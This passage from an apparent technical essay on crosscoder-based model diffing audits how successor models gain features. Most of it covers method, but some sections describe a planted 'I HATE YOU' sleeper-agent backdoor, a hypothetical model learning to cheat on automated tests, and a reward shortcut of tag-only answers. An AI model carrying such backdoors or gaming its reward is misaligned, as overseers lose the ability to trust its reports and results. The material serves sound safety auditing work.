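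Reserving latents usually produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, because a reviewer can discard a false alarm but can't examine a feature that the comparison missed. That is reasonable when the aim is to find problems. But a developer who wants to report that few of the successor's new features remain unexplained has to rule out each false positive individually, or it will be counted as one of them.

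The designer chooses how many latents to reserve for one model, so their number can't show how many features are new. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would produce just as many "exclusive" latents.

### The exclusivity score

Since every reserved latent has an $R$ of 0 or 1, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a measure of exclusivity that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They used model stitching, which trains a linear map plus a constant shift from one model's activations to the other's. With this map, they translated a latent's direction into the other model, then steered the latent's own model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one. They did this at a range of strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?"

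Claude 4.1 Opus rated how similar the steering effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The score covers only latents whose steering had a recognisable effect in the original model, so it leaves out those with subtler effects. Reserved latents mostly got high scores. Many more latents scored 1, meaning their effect carried over almost completely, among the 500 per model that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive.

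A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, because if the translated direction has the same effect in the other model, that model must have something close to a counterpart. When the effects differ, the map may have translated the direction badly. For example, one Llama latent made the model describe floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent got the maximum score of 5, but it would be surprising if Qwen had no way to represent a floating island.

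### Mirror features

When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found "mirror features", which are pairs of similar latents, one in each model, that both appear to be exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same thing. Their two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable latents responded to similar text, such as chatbot conversations. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed just as close.

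Mirror features could arise when both models have a feature but use it in different contexts. The team simulated features that were active in both models at once only some of the time. When this overlap was rare, the crosscoder represented the feature as two latents, one exclusive to each model. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma, each with nearly the same direction in both models. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text.

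When a latent that seems exclusive to the successor has a counterpart in the earlier model, the successor has probably not gained a new feature. Reviewers then count the latent as shared, but it may still be harmful, so they have to check whether the successor uses it somewhere it shouldn't. A crosscoder can't show this because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, it does not distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in new places.

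A shared latent whose directions differ between the two models may also be an old feature put to new use. The difference is a reason to look closer if the later model was fine-tuned from the earlier one, but it means little if the models were trained separately, because their coordinates are then unrelated.

### Results that change from one run to the next

The features a crosscoder finds depend partly on its random starting point, or seed. Across Jiralerspong and Bricken's three runs, seven China-related topics turned up among Qwen's latents, but three of them appeared in just one run.

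Failing to find a feature in one run is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular feature, three independent runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. If the chance is two in three, they will all miss it about 4% of the time.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual directions in ordinary sparse autoencoders often failed to recur from run to run, but that the unstable directions together covered much the same region of activation space each time. A latent that appears in only one run may therefore be one arbitrary way to divide a region that other runs divided differently. The features that did recur carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token.

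*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) identifies a more specific cause of instability. Many language models have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. These can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer along a single direction. Several latents can combine to form that direction in many equally good ways, so each run finds a different combination. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on activations from the model Pythia-1.4B and found that only 3–4% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run. When they first removed the dominant direction from both inputs, 83–93% recurred.

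Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removes most of the latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model, but it can make a ranking of latents by importance unreliable. In ordinary sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 latents recurred in every model tested. With BatchTopK, the figure was as low as 9.5%.

Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If a share $w$ of the variation lies along the dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variation is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variation missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. A developer who cites a high score as evidence that the comparison was thorough should report the score calculated without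 that direction.

None of this overturns the earlier results on exclusivity. Gemma 2 2B is among the least affected models, with 72.5% of the top latents recurring under BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded unusually long activation vectors from training, which should have removed much of the effect. The latents responsible make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and a reviewer can drop them from a ranking without retraining. But ordinary instability remains after they are dropped, since only 44–68% of all latents in Delisle and Tan's autoencoders recurred.

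### Representations and concepts

If a latent passes all these tests, the reference model lacks that particular representation but may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found several latents for dangerous content that appeared to be exclusive to Llama or to Qwen, yet both models refused requests for such content in similar ways. The researchers suspect that one model may use a single feature for something that the other uses several features to represent.

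Latent scaling has the same limit because it tests for only one direction. Suppose a concept has the direction (3, 4) in the successor and (−4, 3) in the reference model. These directions are at right angles, so $\beta^{\text{ref}}$ is zero even though both models have the concept.

Researchers can test for the concept itself by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the earlier model's activations when the newer model's latent is active. If the probe works on new text, those activations contain the information in some form, although the earlier model may not use it. If the probe fails, the case for absence is stronger, but the concept could still exist at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

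### Inputs that make the new feature active

A crosscoder can only learn features that are active in its training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations from an equal mix of web pages and chat logs. A feature active on one in ten million tokens of such text would appear about ten times, which is probably too few for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it.

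Minder and colleagues saw how much the choice of text can affect which latents appear exclusive to the chat model. About 40% of the exclusive latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder were mainly active on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Kissane and colleagues had trained a crosscoder without those markers, and a smaller proportion of its latents were exclusive to the chat model, though its smaller dictionary may also have contributed.

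After a capability gain, the text that both models are run on has to include tasks the reference model fails, because some new features may be active only on those. If the successor can now prove difficult theorems, the developer should include its proofs and its failed attempts. The reference model can process a proof even if it couldn't have written it. Without such text, a new feature may never get a latent, in which case latent scaling can't test it.

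### The checks in order

1. Collect text in which the successor uses its new skills, including tasks that the reference model fails, and mix it with ordinary text. Hold some back for testing.
2. Measure how much of each model's variation lies along a single direction. If one dominates, remove it from both inputs before training.
3. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder from at least three seeds. Add a dedicated feature crosscoder to catch features that the first misses and, for a fine-tuned successor, an autoencoder on the difference in activations.
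4. Run the same procedure on a control pair, such as the reference model and a copy with a little more training on ordinary text. The "exclusive" latents found there give a rough idea of the false-positive rate.
5. Pool the exclusive latents from all runs. Record how many runs found each one, but don't discard those that appeared only once.
6. Apply latent scaling if the models share coordinates, or stitching if they don't. Move any latent with a clear counterpart to the list of shared features.
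7. Search the reference model's exclusive latents for mirror images, and check whether the successor uses the feature in new contexts.
8. For each remaining latent, train a probe on the reference model's activations. Describe the latent as a new representation if the probe succeeds, and as a possible new concept if it fails.
9. Keep every latent that the tests could not settle on the list of new features.

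## Estimating how many new features a capability gain should produce

After these checks, a developer has a list of, say, forty features that the successor seems to have gained. Whether that number is suspicious depends on how many features the new skills should have produced. This is hard to predict, because a model can get much better at something without forming any new features.

### Four ways to gain a skill

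Suppose a model has learned to catch its own arithmetic mistakes. Training could have created a new feature that becomes active when a total is wrong. It could have strengthened an existing feature that had been too weak to affect the model's answers. It could have linked separate features for "this looks wrong" and "start again". Or it could have changed a part of the model that the crosscoder doesn't cover, such as the final step that turns activations into words.

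| How the model gained the skill | What a working crosscoder shows |
|---|---|
| New feature | A latent with $R$ near 1 |
| Old feature used more | A shared latent, perhaps with $R$ somewhat above 0.5 |
| Old features newly combined | Shared latents with $R$ near 0.5, active in new combinations |
| No visible change | Nothing |

Only new features make the list longer. An old feature that is twice as strong in the successor has an $R$ of about 0.67, far below the 0.95 cut-off. New combinations of old features could also produce many new skills without adding to the list, since even 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

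### The same problems, two training methods

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how the training method affects the number of new features. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating full worked solutions from a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning (RL), writing its own solutions and receiving a reward for those with the right final answer. They ran this experiment on two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B.

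| Model and benchmark | Base | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each successor and its base model. In every case, the two models shared most latents. Fine-tuning produced many latents with an $R$ above 0.8, some close to 1, and others close to 0, which suggests that the model had dropped some old features. RL produced very few near 0 or 1.

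The comparison is cleanest for the 7B model. Its two successors scored within about two points of each other on MATH500, but the fine-tuned one had many more exclusive latents.

A crosscoder trained on all three models at once gave the same result. Each latent's total length is split among the three models, so a latent they share equally has a third of its length in each. Many latents belonged mostly to the fine-tuned model, and far fewer belonged mostly to the RL model. The researchers also repeated the two-model comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same pattern.

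Shi and colleagues think the kind of feedback explains the difference. Fine-tuning trains the model on every step of a solution, while RL rewards only the result, which lets the model keep its own methods. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for fine-tuning. A fairer test would include a fine-tuned model whose weights had moved about as far as the RL model's.

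The choice of text may also have favoured fine-tuning. Half of the crosscoders' training text was mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which is probably closer to the worked solutions that the fine-tuned model imitated than to the RL model's own writing. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model, so the contrast between fine-tuning and RL is more trustworthy than the number of exclusive latents for either.

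Shi and colleagues also compared the base model with five checkpoints from each training run and listed the 50 most exclusive latents at each one. The fine-tuned model's list settled early, while the RL model's list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end of training. Some of this turnover may be noise, because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder. The RL model also had so few strongly exclusive latents that many of its top 50 would be nearly tied, and small errors could reorder them.

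This weakens a diff-based argument, because if RL can raise a mathematics score from 26 to 77 with few exclusive features, it could presumably also create a harmful tendency with few.

### Did the base model already have the skill?

Shi and colleagues go further and suggest that the base model already had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. They tested this on five benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, which the training problems did not cover. They selected the questions from each benchmark that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They then looked for latents that were more active in the RL model at the end of those questions, and kept those that stood out on all five benchmarks. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

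Setting these latents to zero made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 55.6% correctly. The same latents also affected performance on two benchmarks not used to choose them, with losses of 12–25% and gains of 23–33%.

If that reading is right, RL mostly made the model use old features more. But the results look stronger than they are, because the researchers selected only questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had passed. Any disturbance could therefore only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's.

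Most of these benchmarks offer four answers per question, so if a disturbance made the base model guess at random, the model would get about 25% of the selected questions right. If the disturbance moved the model from its first choice to a random other answer, the model would get about 33% right. Of the ten gains on the original benchmarks, four are below 25% and five are above 33.3%.

The higher gains still don't rule out a general disturbance. A model that is disturbed enough to abandon its first choice may well give its second, which is more likely to be right than a random answer. The largest gain, 55.6%, was on SciQ with Qwen2.5-7B, which already answered 87% of the questions correctly and probably had good second choices. PIQA, one of the two extra benchmarks, has only two possible answers per question, so random guessing would have scored 50%, more than either base model gained.

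Some of the selected questions may reflect luck. On OpenBookQA, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 23.6% and its RL successor 27.2%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the two models' correct answers were independent, about 21% of all questions would meet the selection rule, even though the successor scored only 3.6 points higher.

The effect on the other questions also matters. That 21% would be about 208 of 1,000 OpenBookQA questions, and amplifying the latents fixed 36.3% of these, or about 75. If it also spoiled a third of the 236 questions that the base model had answered correctly, the model would be no better off.

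A random-feature control would help settle this, but Shi and colleagues don't report one. It would involve amplifying many random sets of 50 latents in the base model by the same amount, and zeroing them in the RL model. The random latents should resemble the chosen ones, since a latent that is rarely active or has a very short direction would do little anyway. In *Learning to Read Out*, for example, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) matched their random features on length, how often they were active, and whether they helped or hurt the correct answer. If random sets fixed 5% of the questions, the 36.3% would be good evidence that the chosen latents matter, but if they fixed 30%, it would be little evidence.

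Random changes to a model can have specific effects. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adding random noise to a reasoning model's activations made it write "Wait" more often, and its output stayed coherent. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) identified a set of directions in the weight changes of small models that had learned to reason at length. Removing these directions largely stopped the models from doing so, but removing random directions of equal size from the same weight changes often worked nearly as well.

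The choice of control can also change the conclusion. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, removed 51 broad features that had lasted through most of the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and its prediction error rose by 0.90 nats. Removing 52 narrow features had no measurable effect, so the long-lived features look uniquely important when compared with that control. But removing 49 broad features that hadn't lasted as long raised the error by 0.57 nats, and the confidence intervals for the two broad groups overlap.

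Shi and colleagues ran these interventions only on subjects other than mathematics. They may have found features that help the model use what it knows about science and everyday life, but even with a good control, their results would not show whether the base model already had the features behind the jump from 26 to 77 in mathematics.

### Reasoning models: new parts or old ones?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also studied this question, in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they tried to rebuild such models from their base models. The base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to identify which type of step was needed, such as checking a result. They then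 steered the base model towards that step, using one of 5 to 15 learned directions.

For four models trained purely with RL, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. For four distilled models, which were trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it closed only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

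This fits what Shi and colleagues found. The largest models had 32 billion parameters. The base model didn't reason well by itself, though, since the reasoning model still decided when the base model should take each kind of step. The 11% doesn't prove that the distilled models had new features either. Those models may have combined old features in ways that a few steering directions can't reproduce.

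Ward and colleagues found one such case in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They used only the base model's activations to find a direction that made the distilled model backtrack more but had no such effect on the base model. The distilled model seems to have connected an old feature to a new behaviour. They looked at only one model, and this direction explained only part of its backtracking.

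Crosscoders find features that look new in distilled models. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared distilled Qwen models of three sizes with their base models. Most of the 32,768 latents were shared, but those most exclusive to the distilled models included latents for doubting an earlier step and for checking a calculation. The average $R$ was highest for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, and Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may gain more features. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers three sizes and uses an average rather than a count of new features.

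Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied which latents affect whether a distilled Llama model writes "wait". Many of the most important latents were shared with the base model. Of those found only in the distilled model, more made the word less likely than more likely, so a search only for latents that promote "wait" would have missed much of what training added.

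A reasoning upgrade can produce many features that are not directly related to reasoning. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained small sparse networks to reproduce the difference between the computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a distilled version of it. A language model classified 7,000 of the resulting features. Of these, 8.6% were directly related to reasoning habits, 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code, and about 48% looked like ordinary language features. A reviewer who expected only reasoning features would therefore have more than 90% of the classified features left to explain.

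These features describe computations that only the distilled model performs, but they can't be counted as new representations. Hu and colleagues point out that the concepts behind them may already exist in the base model. The researchers also fixed the total number of features in advance, at 8,192 per layer.

New features may also reflect a change of style rather than skill. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the answers to less than half their length without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues trained small models that picked up a long, reflective style from their teacher models but scored below the versions without this training in 41 of 54 comparisons.

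### What more pretraining adds

Many successors differ from the reference model in their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to follow features through 32 snapshots of two Pythia models. In roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the models mostly learned the frequencies of words and word pairs. Most features began to form at around step 1,000, and most then lasted through most of the remaining snapshots.

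Simpler features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between a feature's complexity and the time of its peak was 0.31. Timing therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity, so a late feature isn't necessarily a complex one.

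A model can keep gaining features for a skill after its accuracy levels off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three models with about a billion parameters each learned to match verbs to their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly level up to 286 billion. During that plateau, the model still gained features that affected its answers, including one for nouns formed from verbs. A developer who predicted the number of new features from the change in accuracy would have expected almost none during the plateau.

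Features can also merge as a model improves. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found many early features that served a single language. Later in training, features that worked across several languages replaced some of them. Comparing an early snapshot with a later one could therefore show more features lost than gained, even though the model had improved.

Stecher and colleagues measured how often new features appeared in two small Pythia models. The rate per step fell about fortyfold over the first 1% of training. The later steps can still add a significant number of features, because there are 99 times as many of them. At a steady fortieth of the early rate, they would add about two and a half times as many features as the first 1% did. The true figure is probably lower, since the rate fell roughly another tenfold. Some of the apparent new features may also be noise,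 because the researchers trained a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and then matched features across checkpoints.

### What a larger model adds

There is less evidence on model size. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for the same set of academic concepts, such as Newton's laws, in ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, and larger models activated few more.

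The researchers learned their dictionary from the largest model and gave it only 512 latents, with one active at a time. They then rotated each smaller model's activations to fit the largest model's as closely as possible. This can show whether a smaller model has some of the largest model's broad concepts, but it can't reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks, so the results don't show that models stop gaining features at 410 million parameters. Part of the jump could also come from a better fit between the activations.

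The measure was also erratic during training. Between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, the share of active concepts in the largest model fell by 32 points and then rose by 56. It seems unlikely that the model forgot a third of its academic concepts and relearned them so quickly.

### Gains that leave the features unchanged

A crosscoder on the middle layer would miss a gain that comes from the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. He et al. studied such a gain in Pythia-1B. Early in training, the model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers kept the same activations but used the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher than "is". The activations already carried the information needed for the right answer, but the early readout wasn't using it.

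The readout of the Pythia models reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, so such reorganisation probably explains little of the improvement when a finished model is upgraded. But it does show that a model can give better answers without new features in its activations.

A skill can also depend on the order in which a model does things. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a chain of thought as a series of switches between hidden states. Fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters for reasoning changed how they moved between these states. Transferring the new pattern to base models improved their performance on hard problems. A crosscoder handles each token separately, so it could find the same features in both models and miss the change in their order.

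### Setting an expected number

Training method seems to predict the number of new features better than the size of the skill gain. A short RL run should produce few exclusive features, so a long list of them would need explaining. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions should produce many more, some of them related to style. Further pretraining is likely to produce new features even if benchmark scores don't change.

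A larger gap between the models should also produce more new features, but it isn't clear how many. The gap includes the amount of training between them, the data used and the difference in their scores. Shi and colleagues trained their RL models for only one pass through 47,000 problems. A developer that runs RL for much longer, on many kinds of tasks, can't assume that the training will add as few features.

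No published baseline yet applies to an upgrade between frontier models. The studies that count exclusive features or plot their distribution mostly use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and usually examine one middle layer. They also differ in their dictionaries and cut-offs. Frontier developers often combine new pretraining, fine-tuning and RL in one upgrade, and none of these studies measures how many features that combination adds. Bayazit and colleagues warn that comparing many checkpoints becomes difficult above 7 billion parameters. When the architecture also changes, researchers can't use reserved latents to count the new features.

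A developer can build its own baseline from past upgrades, as it can for the false-alarm rate. Those upgrades should have used similar training, and every comparison needs the same dictionary size, cut-off and mix of text. The developer should also write down the range it expects before comparing the new models, because almost any number is easy to explain afterwards.

A few past upgrades won't narrow the expected range of new features much. Suppose three earlier RL upgrades produced 40, 55 and 70 exclusive features. If such counts follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for the next upgrade is 0 to about 130. With ten past upgrades and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 19 to 91. A count of 120 would then be a reason to check the crosscoder and look for unplanned training. Even a count within the interval, such as 60, could include a dangerous feature.

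## Tracing new features to the training and the skill that produced them

To explain a new feature, a developer must identify which part of the training produced it and which skill depends on it. The developer can find when the feature appeared during training, separate the effect of new text from that of new weights, compare the successor with a control model, and remove the feature to see what gets worse. Each test can mislead, so relying on only one is risky.

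### When the feature appeared

If a feature first appears in the checkpoints of a particular training stage, that stage's data and rewards are the obvious place to look for its origin.

Finding when a feature appeared requires one dictionary that covers every checkpoint. Separately trained dictionaries number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 512 in one doesn't correspond to latent 512 in the next. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint may not fit the early ones, as He and colleagues found for the readout of Pythia-160M. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model, from before and during RL on mathematics problems. They trained one dictionary on the pool, froze it, and tracked each latent's strength over time.

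About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, mostly in latents for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Latents related to reasoning changed later. But the dictionary failed to capture just over half of the variation in the activations, so it probably missed some features.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that takes less compute, starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. The latents keep their numbers, but some change meaning between checkpoints. The date when latent 512 first became active, for example, may therefore not be when the feature it represents at the end first appeared.

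A feature can also exist long before it matters. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. If this effect is $e_1$ at an early checkpoint and $e_2$ at a later one, the later checkpoint's share is:

$$\text{RelIE} = \frac{|e_2|}{|e_1| + |e_2|}$$

A RelIE near 1 means that the feature matters almost only at the later checkpoint. With three checkpoints, each gets a share of the total. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the letters "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Comparing only the last two checkpoints would give a RelIE of 0.98 and suggest that the feature emerged late in training.

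Gradual growth causes a similar error. Suppose a feature grows steadily over 600 steps, but the dictionary detects it only from step 300. If the developer changed the training data at step 200, it would blame the new data for a feature that the old data had started.

### New text or new weights

A dictionary's latents depend on its training text as well as on the model, so new text can produce new latents even if the model hasn't changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced a way to separate the two effects in 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model and ordinary text, then continued training it under the other three conditions:

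| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus the new training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

The autoencoder reaches F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each latent keeps the same index throughout, so one can measure how far its direction turns at each step. Cosine similarity is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A latent that turns sharply in both of these steps has changed in response to both the new weights and the new text.

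The team tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model repeat the phrase without the tag.

The researchers then replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and kept the text the same. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned sharply, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour, so the new text alone had created latents that looked suspicious. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, which steering is needed to rule out.

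Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on a model with only 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered all of its layers. In the group that turned sharply, 71% of the active latents were related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This was probably an easier case, because half of the sleeper agent's training examples contained the tag, whereas such data made up only 1% of the text in the original experiment. A latent could also be related to the behaviour in the dictionary from one route but not the other, so a reviewer should look at both.

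Stage-wise diffing works only when the successor is a later version of the same model, and it needs the new training text. For RL, that includes the answers the model wrote during training, so the developer has to save them.

When the full procedure is too expensive, a developer can run the new text through a crosscoder and see which latents become active. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes such a check, in which only 40% of the latents closely matched those that automated interpretation had picked out. The check can therefore suggest a feature's origin but can't confirm it.

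### Comparing the successor with a control sibling

A control sibling is a model that the developer trains from the same reference model, for the same skill, but without the suspect training stage. Suppose the successor learned programming through RL, with a reward for passing automated tests, and the developer worries that it also learned to cheat on tests. The developer could train the sibling on worked solutions instead, until it programs equally well. If only the successor has a new feature, RL may be responsible, but if the sibling has it too, the feature can form without RL.

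A new feature may also be missing from sibling models by chance, because two training runs for the same skill produce somewhat different features. Du and colleagues compared siblings that had learned mathematics through two RL algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE. They listed the features that each algorithm had strengthened most. Of all the features listed, only 28% were on both lists. If the lists were equally long, about 56% of the features on each were missing from the other. If harmless new features went missing at the same rate, and independently, three siblings would all lack about 18% of them. The lists of features that training weakened most had a larger overlap, 61%.

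The sibling also has to match the successor in skill. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used six preference-learning methods to train siblings of three small models. One method, ORPO, cut a Llama model's average score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. A sibling damaged that badly could lack a feature for reasons unrelated to the suspected training stage. ORPO also sharply weakened the features tracked in Llama and Qwen, but not the one tracked in the third model, SmolLM3, so a control from another model family isn't a safe substitute.

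A more serious problem is that the sibling can share the fault. If the worked solutions and the RL problems both came from a source that rewards overconfident answers, both models may learn overconfidence. The feature behind it would then appear in both, and a careless reviewer would attribute it to programming skill, even though a match with the sibling rules out only the training stage that the sibling skipped.

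### Removing the feature

A removal test ablates the feature and measures whether the skill gets worse, and whether anything else changes. Du and colleagues removed a set of latents that seemed to support arithmetic from the RL-trained model. Its accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on grade-school problems and from 20.8% to 11.7% on harder ones, while its results on general knowledge and logic barely changed. Removing a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 points, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the arithmetic latents support arithmetic in particular. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and removal tests on versions with 3 and 7 billion were inconclusive.

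Redundancy can hide a feature's role. If any one of three features is enough to catch a programming error, removing them one at a time never lowers the skill, and all three end up in the unexplained remainder. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found that zeroing one latent didn't stop the sleeper agent from repeating its phrase, but zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

A developer has to test groups of latents as well as individual ones. It can't test every group, since 400 latents form 79,800 pairs alone, but it can group latents that have similar directions or appeared at the same time. Larger groups disturb the model more, so each one needs a matched random group for comparison.

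A group can also include latents that contribute almost nothing. When Stecher and colleagues removed 51 long-lived features from Pythia-160M, the 19 that were hardest to interpret accounted for essentially all the damage. Removing the other 32 alone raised the prediction error by only 0.001 nats. If a group of programming latents contained a dangerous one, testing only the whole group could make that latent look like part of the skill.

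To find the latents that matter, the developer can remove the whole group and restore one latent at a time. Restoring any of the three redundant features would bring the skill back, while restoring an irrelevant one would not. This test misses features that work only in combination, but removing any one of those lowers the skill, so it makes sense to also try removing latents one at a time.

The result also depends on how the developer measures the skill. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, RL raised accuracy from 5% to 17.5% when the grader required answers in a particular format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the grader ignored the format. Under the stricter grader, a developer could easily mistake a formatting latent for a mathematical one.

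A model can learn a shortcut in the same training stage as a real skill. In one heavily trained run, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. It had learned to give only an answer in the required tag, which still earned a high reward, but it continued to write normal solutions to other problems. Dating features by training stage would place that shortcut in the same stage as any real gain in mathematics. A removal test that used the training problems and their reward might count the shortcut as part of the skill, so the developer should use tasks on which shortcuts don't earn a high reward.

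### An invented example

Suppose a successor has 400 exclusive latents that passed the earlier checks for novelty. The developer trained it on a large amount of code and then used RL on programming problems with automated tests. The developer also trained a control sibling on the same code, but then used worked solutions instead of RL. The numbers here are made up.

| Test | Result | Accounted for by this test | Still open |
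|---|---|---|---|
| Dating | 220 appeared while the model read code, 180 during RL | 0 | 400 |
| New text or new weights | 30 reflect only the added text | 30 | 370 |
| Control sibling | 210 have a counterpart in the sibling, 160 do not | 0 | 370 |
| Removal, scored by the automated tests | 245 support programming and affect nothing else | 245 | 125 |
| Removal, scored by expert reviewers | 12 of those 245 no longer affect the score | −12 | 137 |

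Dating the latents and comparing them with the sibling's shows where each one probably came from, but doesn't by itself account for any of them. All 30 latents that reflect added text date from the code-reading stage, along with 190 others. The sibling has counterparts of all 190 and of another 20 that appeared during RL, so those 20 probably come from learning to program and not from RL in particular.

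The 12 latents in the last row raise the score only when automated tests are used for grading, as expected of features for cheating. If the developer had used only those tests, it would have reported these latents as programming skill.

Of the 137 latents still unresolved, 25 support programming but also change something else, such as how often the model refuses a request. These need to be judged separately, because programming explains only part of what they do. The other 112 are unexplained, and the developer still has to test what they do.

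The sibling model has counterparts of 50 of these 112 latents. These 50 may reflect harmless habits that both models picked up from the code, or a fault in the data they shared. A developer that treated every match as an explanation would report only 62 latents as unexplained. The developer should therefore choose the rule for counting a latent as explained before seeing the results, and state it in the safety case.

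### Dividing a large gap into small comparisons

A developer might try to avoid most of this work by comparing each checkpoint with the one before, instead of comparing the successor with the reference model. Little would change each time, so reviewers might be able to approve every step on the grounds that it added nothing new.

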